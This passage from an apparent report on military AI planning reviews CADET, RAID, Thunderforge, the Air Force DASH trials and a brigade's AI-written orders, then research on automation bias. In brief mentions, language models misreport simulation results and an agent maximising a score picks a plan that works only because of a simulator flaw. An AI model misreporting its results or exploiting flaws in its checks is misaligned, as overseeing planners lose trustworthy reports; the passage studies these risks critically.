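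In exchange, they gave up any guarantee of finding the best plan. CADET could not invent a sophisticated strategy, and it would work out the details of the commander's idea even if that idea was poor.

When a plan broke its own limits, for instance because a unit could not arrive in time, CADET's designers had the program finish the plan and highlight the problem, whereas many planning programs would go back and try something else. The designers had found that officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to take the risk, and could judge this better with the whole plan in front of them. The problem was also often in the commander's original sketch, which the program was not allowed to change.

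Users could watch CADET build a plan about ten tasks at a time and step in at any stage. Kott and colleagues observed that they typically did so only a few times before they became confident in the program and let it run to the end. This saved time, but users were confident because the steps looked sensible, not because the steps had been tested in battle. For example, an officer could follow every step of the bombardment rule without learning how often a real enemy would fire.

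### A blind test with nine judges

The developers compared CADET with human staffs by having judges grade plans from both. The judges did not know that a computer had produced some of the plans.

The plans covered five brigade attacks from earlier Army exercises. For each attack, the team had the original sketch and the matrix that a human staff had drawn up by hand. They gave the same sketch to CADET, and a retired Army officer spent about 20 minutes correcting CADET's matrix, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries. The team then made two versions of every matrix, which gave 20 packages. One version kept the original style. For the other, they tidied human plans to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET plans to make them look human.

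Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each reviewed four packages, each for a different attack. They graded every plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and again for completeness, with 5 meaning typical current quality. They also described how each plan compared with the ones they usually saw.

| Plans | Average grade |
|---|---|
| All CADET plans | 4.2 |
| All human plans | 4.4 |
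| CADET plans in their original style | 4.4 |
| Human plans in their original style | 3.9 |

CADET did better in two of the attacks, the human staffs in two, and one was a draw. Individual grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the difference between the averages of 4.2 and 4.4 was not statistically significant. These averages imply that the human plans the team had tidied up scored best, at about 5. With so much variation this may be chance, but presentation could easily have mattered as much as who wrote the plan. Some judges strongly disliked the size of CADET's matrices, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on so much detail.

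The lack of a significant difference does not prove the plans were equally good. Nine judges reviewed four packages each, for a total of 36 reviews. If half of these were of CADET plans and the reviews were independent, the results would be compatible with CADET's plans being anywhere from about a point and a half worse than the staffs' plans to about a point better. A larger test could have narrowed that range.

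Experienced officers, reading on paper, found CADET's plans about as convincing as a staff's. Nobody carried out the plans, even in a simulation, so the grades do not show which would have worked against an enemy trying to defeat them. A human commander also supplied the initial idea for every plan, and a human edited CADET's plans at the end, so the test covered only the detailed work in between. The Air Force trials of 2025, described in Breaking Defense (2026), also depended on judgements of whether plans were viable.

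The saving in time is much clearer. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, against an estimated 16 for a staff. That is 40 times faster, though the developers overstated it as "almost two orders of magnitude." They had no records of how long the original staffs had worked, so they relied on estimates from people who knew similar exercises. They also left out the time needed to enter the sketch, assuming that a future headquarters would receive it in digital form.

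### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

The Army had already tested CADET with officers in an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, funded in fiscal year 2000. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part. After four hours of training, they split into two groups of four. One group planned by hand, and the other used CADET and several programs for entering the commander's idea. The next day the groups swapped methods and planned a similar battle.

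The officers using the software changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in CADET's matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. But the same officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, which was much larger and more detailed than the ones they were used to, so they may have left some errors in place because they didn't notice them. The experimenters could have checked this by planting a few mistakes and counting how many the officers caught.

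Rasch and colleagues suggested that the matrix works well as shorthand for a planner's own thinking but badly for presenting someone else's. An officer who has spent four hours arguing over a plan needs only a few words in each box to remember why an attack starts at 05:30, but a reader of CADET's matrix had no such memory.

The experiment also tested a common fear that software would make plans predictable. The researchers saw no sign of this, which is unsurprising because the officers still drew the sketches themselves. The experiment had two groups and lasted two days, so the researchers did not claim statistical validity.

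The team had connected existing prototypes cheaply, mainly by passing files between them, and most of the training covered workarounds, such as how to avoid crashes. Officers had to enter the commander's idea in two separate programs, which was not necessarily quicker than drawing it by hand. Changing the matrix did not update the sketch. The software could save several hours, but only later in the process, after someone had entered the information.

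### RAID and Deep Green

DARPA's next project dealt with the enemy's behaviour, the part of CADET that was hardest to check. *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, a 2004 call for proposals, asked for software to anticipate enemy actions during an operation and listed Alexander Kott, one of CADET's developers, as the contact. RAID supported a company commander fighting guerrillas in a city. It predicted where enemy teams would go over the next 30 minutes and recommended moves in response.

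*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments run in 2005. The same commander fought each simulated battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts. Experienced players controlled the enemy and did not know which they were facing. RAID's side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in four. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott reported a statistical significance of 81 percent, well short of the 95 percent researchers usually look for.

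RAID did better at the narrower job of predicting movement, where the staff's average error was twice RAID's. In one battle it identified an enemy team on the flank as "cowardly." The commander left that flank without reinforcements and kept advancing, and the team never attacked.

Two conditions of the experiments were artificial. Both sides could see every unit on the map, as in chess, and the commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations because the researchers wanted to measure how good the advice was. The experiments therefore do not show whether a commander who was free to ignore RAID would have followed it.

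In later experiments, the commander's side began with information on only about a fifth of the enemy. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports how far the estimated enemy positions were from the real ones. Kott and Milks drew a circle around each estimate and enlarged the circles until half of the actual enemy fell inside them. With RAID, the radius was 50 metres or less in 34 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the staff. The measure ignores the half of the enemy that was hardest to locate, and Kott and Milks warned that a stricter measure might have given a significantly different result.

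Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, attribute the staff's errors mainly to fixed expectations. The officers assumed that the enemy would follow a familiar pattern and discounted reports that contradicted it. Commanders with more accurate estimates also tended to win by larger margins. These findings are a good argument for showing a staff a second opinion, but a program with fixed rules can make the same mistake if the enemy does something the program's developers did not expect.

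DARPA's Deep Green project, which was under way by 2008, left the planning to the commander and tried to predict the consequences. The commander would draw a plan on a screen, and one part of the software would interpret the drawing. Another part, Blitzkrieg, would simulate many ways the battle might develop. A third, Crystal Ball, would use reports from the field to update the likelihood of each one and alert the commander to the most important choices, so that the staff could prepare for a decision before it became urgent. It is unclear how well the simulations matched real events, or why the project ended.

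### Why the programs did not spread

The surviving accounts follow most of these programs as far as a demonstration or a trial and then stop.

| Program | Latest known stage | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SOCAP | Demonstrations to officers, 1992–95 | Choices that users found hard to follow |
| JADE | Prototype in 1999, later integrated with a military command system | Extent of use unclear |
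| CADET | Army and DARPA experiments, around 2000 | Data entry, loose integration, output that was hard to read |
| RAID | Army field test, with a further trial planned in 2007 | Need for detailed digital data |
| Deep Green | DARPA research project | Unclear |

RAID came closest to field use. The Army tested it at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey with real soldiers and vehicles, and a company commander used it on the move through the Army's existing battle command system. Kott and Milks wrote that the Army was in the process of adopting it, but they relied on reports from 2007 and 2008. The plan at that time was to put RAID's technology into an experimental version of an Army intelligence system and see whether users found it valuable. According to a draft Wikipedia entry, *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, 18 later research projects had used part of the technology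 by 2021. This continued research funding shows that people were still interested in RAID, but it doesn't establish that units were using it.

The best-documented obstacles are data and integration. CADET had only a basic interface because its developers expected it to become part of a larger system, which somebody else would have to build and maintain. It also supported only one user at a time, although planning staffs work in groups. RAID needed a three-dimensional model of the city, down to doors and windows, and could not process the spoken or written reports that soldiers normally send. The rules for breaking down tasks took the most work to write and maintain of any part of CADET. Officers could add many of these rules without a programmer, but not all.

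A lack of money limited the work. The Fort Leavenworth team used whatever prototypes it could connect inexpensively. SOCAP's contract expired in February 1995, a month before its developers learned from the Checkmate demonstration what users wanted. But none of the accounts describes the Pentagon cancelling a program for lack of funds, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Some people also expressed distrust, mostly before they had used the software much. Some experienced planners told CADET's developers that tactics were more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate them. Plebanek's objection was more specific, and better explanations might have answered it. The officers at Fort Leavenworth, who spent longest with the software, asked for simpler data entry and easier editing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers and sponsors, who had reason to play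 down hostility, but they were fairly frank about the crashes and unreadable tables. On balance, the software failed to spread more because of problems with data entry and integration than because of distrust.

Some officers still want to come up with the main idea of a plan themselves. After an exercise in April 2026, an Army brigade said it had found AI useful for several jobs but had left courses of action to its staff (Breaking Defense, 2026). It said this was because language models do not really understand three-dimensional space.

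## Recent AI planning tools and their trials

Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, learn patterns from huge quantities of text instead of relying on hand-written rules as CADET did. They can draft a plan from a commander's written guidance, even for a type of mission that nobody has written rules for. But when a draft contains a mistake, a reviewer has no rule to look up and correct.

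In trials in 2025 and 2026, American staffs got drafts and options from AI tools within seconds or minutes. It is much less clear how good the plans were, or how much work they needed before staffs could use them.

### From guidance to a draft plan

A staff gives the tool the order from higher headquarters, the commander's guidance and data on the available forces, and its model drafts one or more courses of action. Other programs, or copies of the model with different instructions, simulate the drafts and look for weaknesses. The staff then edits or rejects the result.

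COA-GPT is an experimental system that drafts courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) treats it as a representative example of how AI might fit into Army planning. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, sees its speed and the number of options it produces as advantages. But he warns that a model can fit past examples so closely that it fails on a new problem, and that officers may be unable to see how it reached its answer.

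Thunderforge is a larger project that also covers simulating and criticizing plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that helped develop Jigsaw, announced it in March 2025. It uses AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps without a new instruction and use other software. According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents examine a war plan at once, each focusing on a different kind of warfare, and flag weaknesses the planners may have missed. The designers also want the system to search military databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations.

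Scale AI, the company leading the work, explains the simulation step in *The Agentic Coalition* (2026). A planner asks a question in ordinary English, and an agent sends it to a simulator, reads the result, changes one input and runs the simulation again. Staffs now depend on specialists who spend days or weeks on this kind of modelling, and in a crisis it is often the first thing they drop.

Suppose a planner asks whether a brigade can be ashore by day 12. In the agent's first simulation, the brigade arrives on day 14 because the port cannot clear the cargo fast enough. The agent tries a second port, gets an arrival on day 11 and recommends that port. The planner still has to check that the agent entered the port's capacity correctly and that the country that owns the port will let American forces land there. She should also read the simulator's output, since a language model can misreport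 results when summarising them.

Running more simulations does not make up for something the simulator leaves out. An agent that tries thousands of variations and keeps the one with the highest score may pick a plan that works only because of a flaw in the simulation. Gallitelli gives an older example of a misleading score from the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead and units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. In a later survey, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count had been an effective measure.

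Four serving officers suggest in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) that a language model can also play the enemy. They think planners who refine a draft over several exchanges with a model could finish in hours instead of days, but they report no trial of this. If the same model writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same countermove both times.

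### Errors in a well-written draft

CADET could assign only the units in its database, and it left flooding out of every plan unless a rule covered it. A language model may well mention flooding in one draft, because it was trained on texts about floods, but the next draft may omit it. The two kinds of program therefore need different checks.

| Error | Rule-based planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
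| Invented facts | Rare, though its data may be wrong | Can name a unit or place that does not exist |
| Omissions | The same ones every time, where a rule is missing | Can vary from one draft to the next |
| Infeasible steps | Occur where a rule or calculation is missing or wrong | Can give a time or distance without calculating it |

The IEEE Spectrum article gives the hypothetical example of a plan that looks convincing but sends a warship through Australia. A map program would catch that mistake at once. A reviewer would find it harder to notice that a ship on a sensible route arrives half a day earlier than its top speed allows. The description of the voyage would read equally well with the right or wrong arrival time, so the reviewer has to do the calculation or have another program do it.

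Developers can reduce these errors by having conventional software calculate times, distances and fuel, and by telling the model to take its facts only from a data set that people have checked. Restricting the model to checked data makes invented units less likely but does little to prevent omissions, because a draft can agree with every entry in the data and still leave out something important.

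### Thunderforge in late 2026

Scale AI won the Thunderforge prototype contract in March 2025, with Microsoft supplying language models and the defence company Anduril supplying modelling software. Thunderforge was meant to speed up large-scale military planning (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). Its first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command (DefenseScoop, 2025), and its intended uses included developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre (Defense One, 2025).

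The clearest government evidence of use dates from that June. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, said that the headquarters would use the tools for the first time in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. The IEEE Spectrum article confirms that the command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a June exercise, and describes the project as still in its early stages.

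Most of the later evidence comes from Scale AI, and it is inconsistent. In a July 2026 paper, the company described its planning systems as "under development and testing" in the Pentagon, but also wrote that agentic systems were "already working in U.S. combatant commands." On its website, Scale AI describes one of the main features in the future tense, saying that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October news summary, describes the technology as deployed at both commands through Thunderforge.

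These statements are consistent if the two commands were trying out a prototype while Scale AI continued to build it, which is the most likely situation in late 2026. Neither command appears to have announced that it has adopted Thunderforge or used it to write an actual operation plan. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, produced target options during the 2026 war with Iran.

The same war led to smaller, quicker projects at USTRANSCOM. Technology specialists worked beside the command's operators and prototyped dozens of apps, some involving AI bots, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). DART's developers had worked in much the same way in 1990. The number of prototypes does not show how many the operators came to rely on.

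### The claim of 36 percent faster planning

In late 2026 Scale AI advertised an eBook about Thunderforge, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. In the advertisement, the company offered to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%."

*Media Monitor*, which summarises a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Mission analysis is the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require, before it develops courses of action. If a staff spends 10 of its 40 planning hours on that stage, a 36 percent cut saves 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total.

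*Media Monitor* attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. A test with control groups would be stronger evidence than most of what exists on these tools, but without a published report, outsiders cannot tell how many teams took part or who judged their work. Neither the Defense Innovation Unit nor the two commands appear to have published a figure, so the 36 percent remains a vendor's claim about one stage of planning.

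Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a student experiment in mission analysis. Fourteen students used standard Army methods with very little help from AI, while two others built AI agents on a commercial data platform to do the analysis. The article presents its findings as a way to speed up mission analysis. However, the two students knew the agents far better than an ordinary staff would know a tool it was given, because they had built them.

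### Three Air Force experiments in 2025

The Air Force has published much more about its own trials. In 2025 it ran three in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software developers had about two weeks to build and test tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during combat. The work was unclassified so that companies could take part.

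| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible | Match a weapon to a target | Produce a course of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Options in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Reported quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |

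The published accounts include few details about how the tools worked. Some tools may have used conventional algorithms, either instead of language models or alongside them.

In the first experiment, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide what they could and should do about each unit or event, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They went through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions.

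The participants always worked unaided first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Army allowed for this in its earlier CADET experiment by having two groups swap methods. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also says the figures came from an "initial analysis."

### Infrared weapons and cloudy skies

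In the July experiment, DASH-2, the tools gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons. The developers first watched crews do the job without help. They then tested their software in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the people using it.

Reports of the software's speed vary widely. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster per option. By the same figures, the wait for a complete set of options was 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*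 that the recommendations came 16 times faster. The two officers may have been describing different runs. None of these figures clearly measures how long it takes to get an option that works, which would matter more to a battle manager.

Some of the options did not work. Claude told The War Zone that the mistakes were subtle (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). For example, a tool could choose an infrared-guided weapon that might suit the target on a clear day, without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include such factors. He also said that people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

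The tools produce so many options that checking them is difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. A list of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones if 70 percent were valid, and 30 if 90 percent were.

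At 20 problems an hour, a battle manager has three minutes for each problem, or 0.6 seconds per option. In practice she will look at the top few options and ignore the rest. She therefore needs to know how often the highest-ranked options are valid, which she can't learn from an average over the whole list. The tools' explanations help only if they cover the factor that matters, and an explanation could be right about a weapon's range but leave out the weather.

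The experiment also showed why battle managers might want such a tool. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. The software's suggestions from outside his own field may be the most valuable to him, but he is also least able to check them.

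### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

In September the Air Force asked for complete courses of action. American, British and Canadian personnel worked on the same kinds of problem as the software, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's. The people took about 19 minutes.

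According to the official account, the machines' recommendations also came up to 90 percent faster. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves about two minutes, whereas Ohlund said the systems could produce options in less than one. This discrepancy hardly matters because the gap in speed is so large, but the comparison of quality needs more caution.

The 97 percent figure is for the best tool only. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools, which may have done much worse. The top score in a trial also tends to overstate a tool's quality, because a tool can come first partly by luck.

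Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that the company that developed that tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This preparation was legitimate, and a military command could do the same. But somebody would have to keep the data in that condition during a war, which Central Command's staff had struggled to do in August 1990.

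The organisers deliberately gave the human participants a hard task and put them under time pressure. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and an hour to solve problems that went beyond their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of the figures they normally used. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the software retained all of it.

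These conditions may be realistic, since crews in a real war may also be tired, inexperienced and short of time. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help people with an unfamiliar problem, but weaker evidence of how the tool would compare with an experienced crew doing its usual job. The 48 percent also casts some doubt on the earlier finding that machine errors were on par with human ones, because matching the people in the first two experiments was not much of an achievement if they did about as badly.

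The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented outputs) during the experiment. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how the assessors decided whether an option was viable, or whether, like the judges in CADET's blind test, they did not know which options came from software.

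The comparison also leaves out the time needed to correct an option. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If an officer needed ten minutes to finish one of these, the whole job would take about 11 minutes instead of 19, which is still a worthwhile saving but much less than 90 percent.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's framework requires to produce a plan that forces can carry out. The tools were prototypes for parts of a larger command system, and the Air Force planned four more experiments for 2026.

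### A brigade's orders at Fort Polk

During an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, thought up the plans themselves and used AI tools to write them down. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on that staff, described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

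Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription program recorded what they said, and 30 minutes later another AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in the Army's standard format.

The staff used AI at several other points:

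- When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a warning order, or advance notice of the mission, within an hour.
- A separate tool prepared a first draft of the mission analysis.
- Once the officers had settled the plan, AI drafted timelines and other documents and helped keep them consistent as the plan changed.
- The executive officer had a tool write hard questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

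The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Army headquarters try to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinate units. A 23-hour planning cycle meets that standard if the operation is about three days away. The captains, who were describing their own unit's work, write that most brigades at the centre take considerably longer, but no second staff planned the same missions without AI for comparison.

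The captains reported that the tools gave units the wrong designations and reversed phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance. The tools also generated plausible names for control measures, such as boundaries or checkpoints, that were not in the original order. Some estimates of travel time were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warned that any of these mistakes could have caused units to miss a meeting with each other or troops to fire on their own side.

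The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume that the AI's output had been checked. Much of it also described a plan that the staff had just made, so an officer who had helped choose the phase lines could see that two of them had been swapped. The battle managers in Las Vegas and the officers reading CADET's matrix did not have this advantage.

Travel times are harder to check from memory. An officer may know that a battalion is supposed to reach a river before dawn without knowing how long the drive takes. Older planning programs calculated such times from routes and speeds, and a staff could use one to check the language model's figures. The captains do not say how many errors the tools made in total, and could report only those somebody noticed.

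The plans officer developed the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for options. People also set the commander's intent, chose the decisive operation, accepted risk, authorized fire and signed orders. The captains believed that these were a commander's responsibilities and that no program could take them over.

Their brigade therefore kept for its staff the task at which the best DASH-3 tool had beaten people. The two results are compatible because the battle managers had an hour to solve problems outside their training, while the brigade staff had most of a day for a type of operation they knew well. The brigade also never compared AI-written options with its own, so its experience does not show which would have been better.

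The tools at Fort Polk ran on an unclassified network with a reliable connection and no enemy trying to cut it. Some commercial models run on distant servers, and a brigade in combat might lose contact with them when it most needed a new order. The captains advised other units to find out which tools would still work on a poor connection, and to practise planning without any of them.

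## When people accept or reject a machine's advice

The Air Force scored the options that AI tools produced, and the captains at Fort Polk listed the errors their section chiefs had caught. Neither the scores nor the lists show how often people act on bad advice without noticing. To measure that, a researcher has to know which advice is wrong, give it to people and count how many follow it. Psychologists were running such experiments by the early 1990s, and three research teams have recently tested how military personnel respond to AI advice.

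### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied much of the field's vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they blamed disuse largely on false alarms. They called it "abuse" when managers and designers automate a job without thinking about the people who must do the rest of it.

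In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had already shown how misuse can develop. Volunteers handled several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who had seen the system perform badly at times kept checking the gauges themselves.

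In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See made calibration, the match between trust and reliability, the aim of good design. They added a second quality, resolution, which is how closely a person's trust follows changes in the system's abilities. Suppose 70 percent of a program's plans are sound, and a planner accepts 70 percent of the sound ones and 70 percent of the flawed ones. Her overall level of trust matches the program's reliability, but the plans she accepts are no more likely to be sound than the ones she rejects.

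### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification transponder was apparently not working, so no reply from the aircraft contradicted the classification.

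Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes automation bias from cases in which procedures require people to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. The shootdowns fit the second description at least as well as the first, and Parasuraman and Riley might have called them abuse of automation.

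The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The system's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But Aegis displayed data for people to interpret and did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. An operator's equipment had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft, on the ground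 at the airport Flight 655 had just left. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read their screens. Telling them to trust the system more might not have helped, because they believed they were reporting what it showed.

Both crews had only minutes to decide. Planners usually have more time and can look for alternatives, but they still sometimes accept a bad suggestion.

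### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

- With the drawing version, the pilot sketched a route leg by leg on a map, and the program worked out the fuel and arrival time.
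- The on-request version could also find the shortest route that kept within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain.
- The automatic version had the same tools but displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested an eastern route through a narrow gap between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, although such storms can grow quickly and could have closed the gap. The researchers considered a western route much better.

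One of the ten pilots with the drawing version chose the eastern route, as did three with the on-request version and four with the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. Most of the pilots who saw the bad suggestion at the start rejected it.

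The pilots talked through their reasoning as they worked, and nine of the ten with the automatic version explored routes on both sides of the storms in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of those who went east had worked out a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end. They then returned to the program's route without examining its weaknesses as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because these pilots had looked for alternatives but compared them badly.

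Another case suggested why drawing a route might make people more careful. To choose the next leg, the ten pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in on a point where the shortest route ran close to a storm, and several began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Six of them stayed farther from the storm, although the closer route was also reasonable that day. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 18 took the closer route it suggested, often after looking only at the national map.

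Pilots working without suggestions also sometimes chose worse routes. In a third case, four of the ten pilots with the drawing version went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Some had never looked at the winds. All but one of the other 20 pilots took the better northern side. In the trap case, one pilot drew a route all the way around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than necessary.

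The research team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) concluded from both groups that a suggestion made early in someone's thinking affects both how they see the situation and which solution they choose. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. A tool that drafts courses of action directly from the commander's guidance makes its suggestion at this early stage.

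### Cadets and members of the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the second group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

Participants had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

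In the easier rounds, a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when the AI's advice was wrong.

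The cadets also sensibly considered how well the source had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. Whether the source was a person or a program made almost no difference. Neither factor had much effect on the public's behaviour.

Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets better calibrated, but their data allow other explanations. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent of the answers right and the public got 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong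 advice, which counts against the idea that familiarity protected the cadets. AI chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier AI rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly all the correct advice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the program from confidence in one's own answer.

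### Israeli strike decisions

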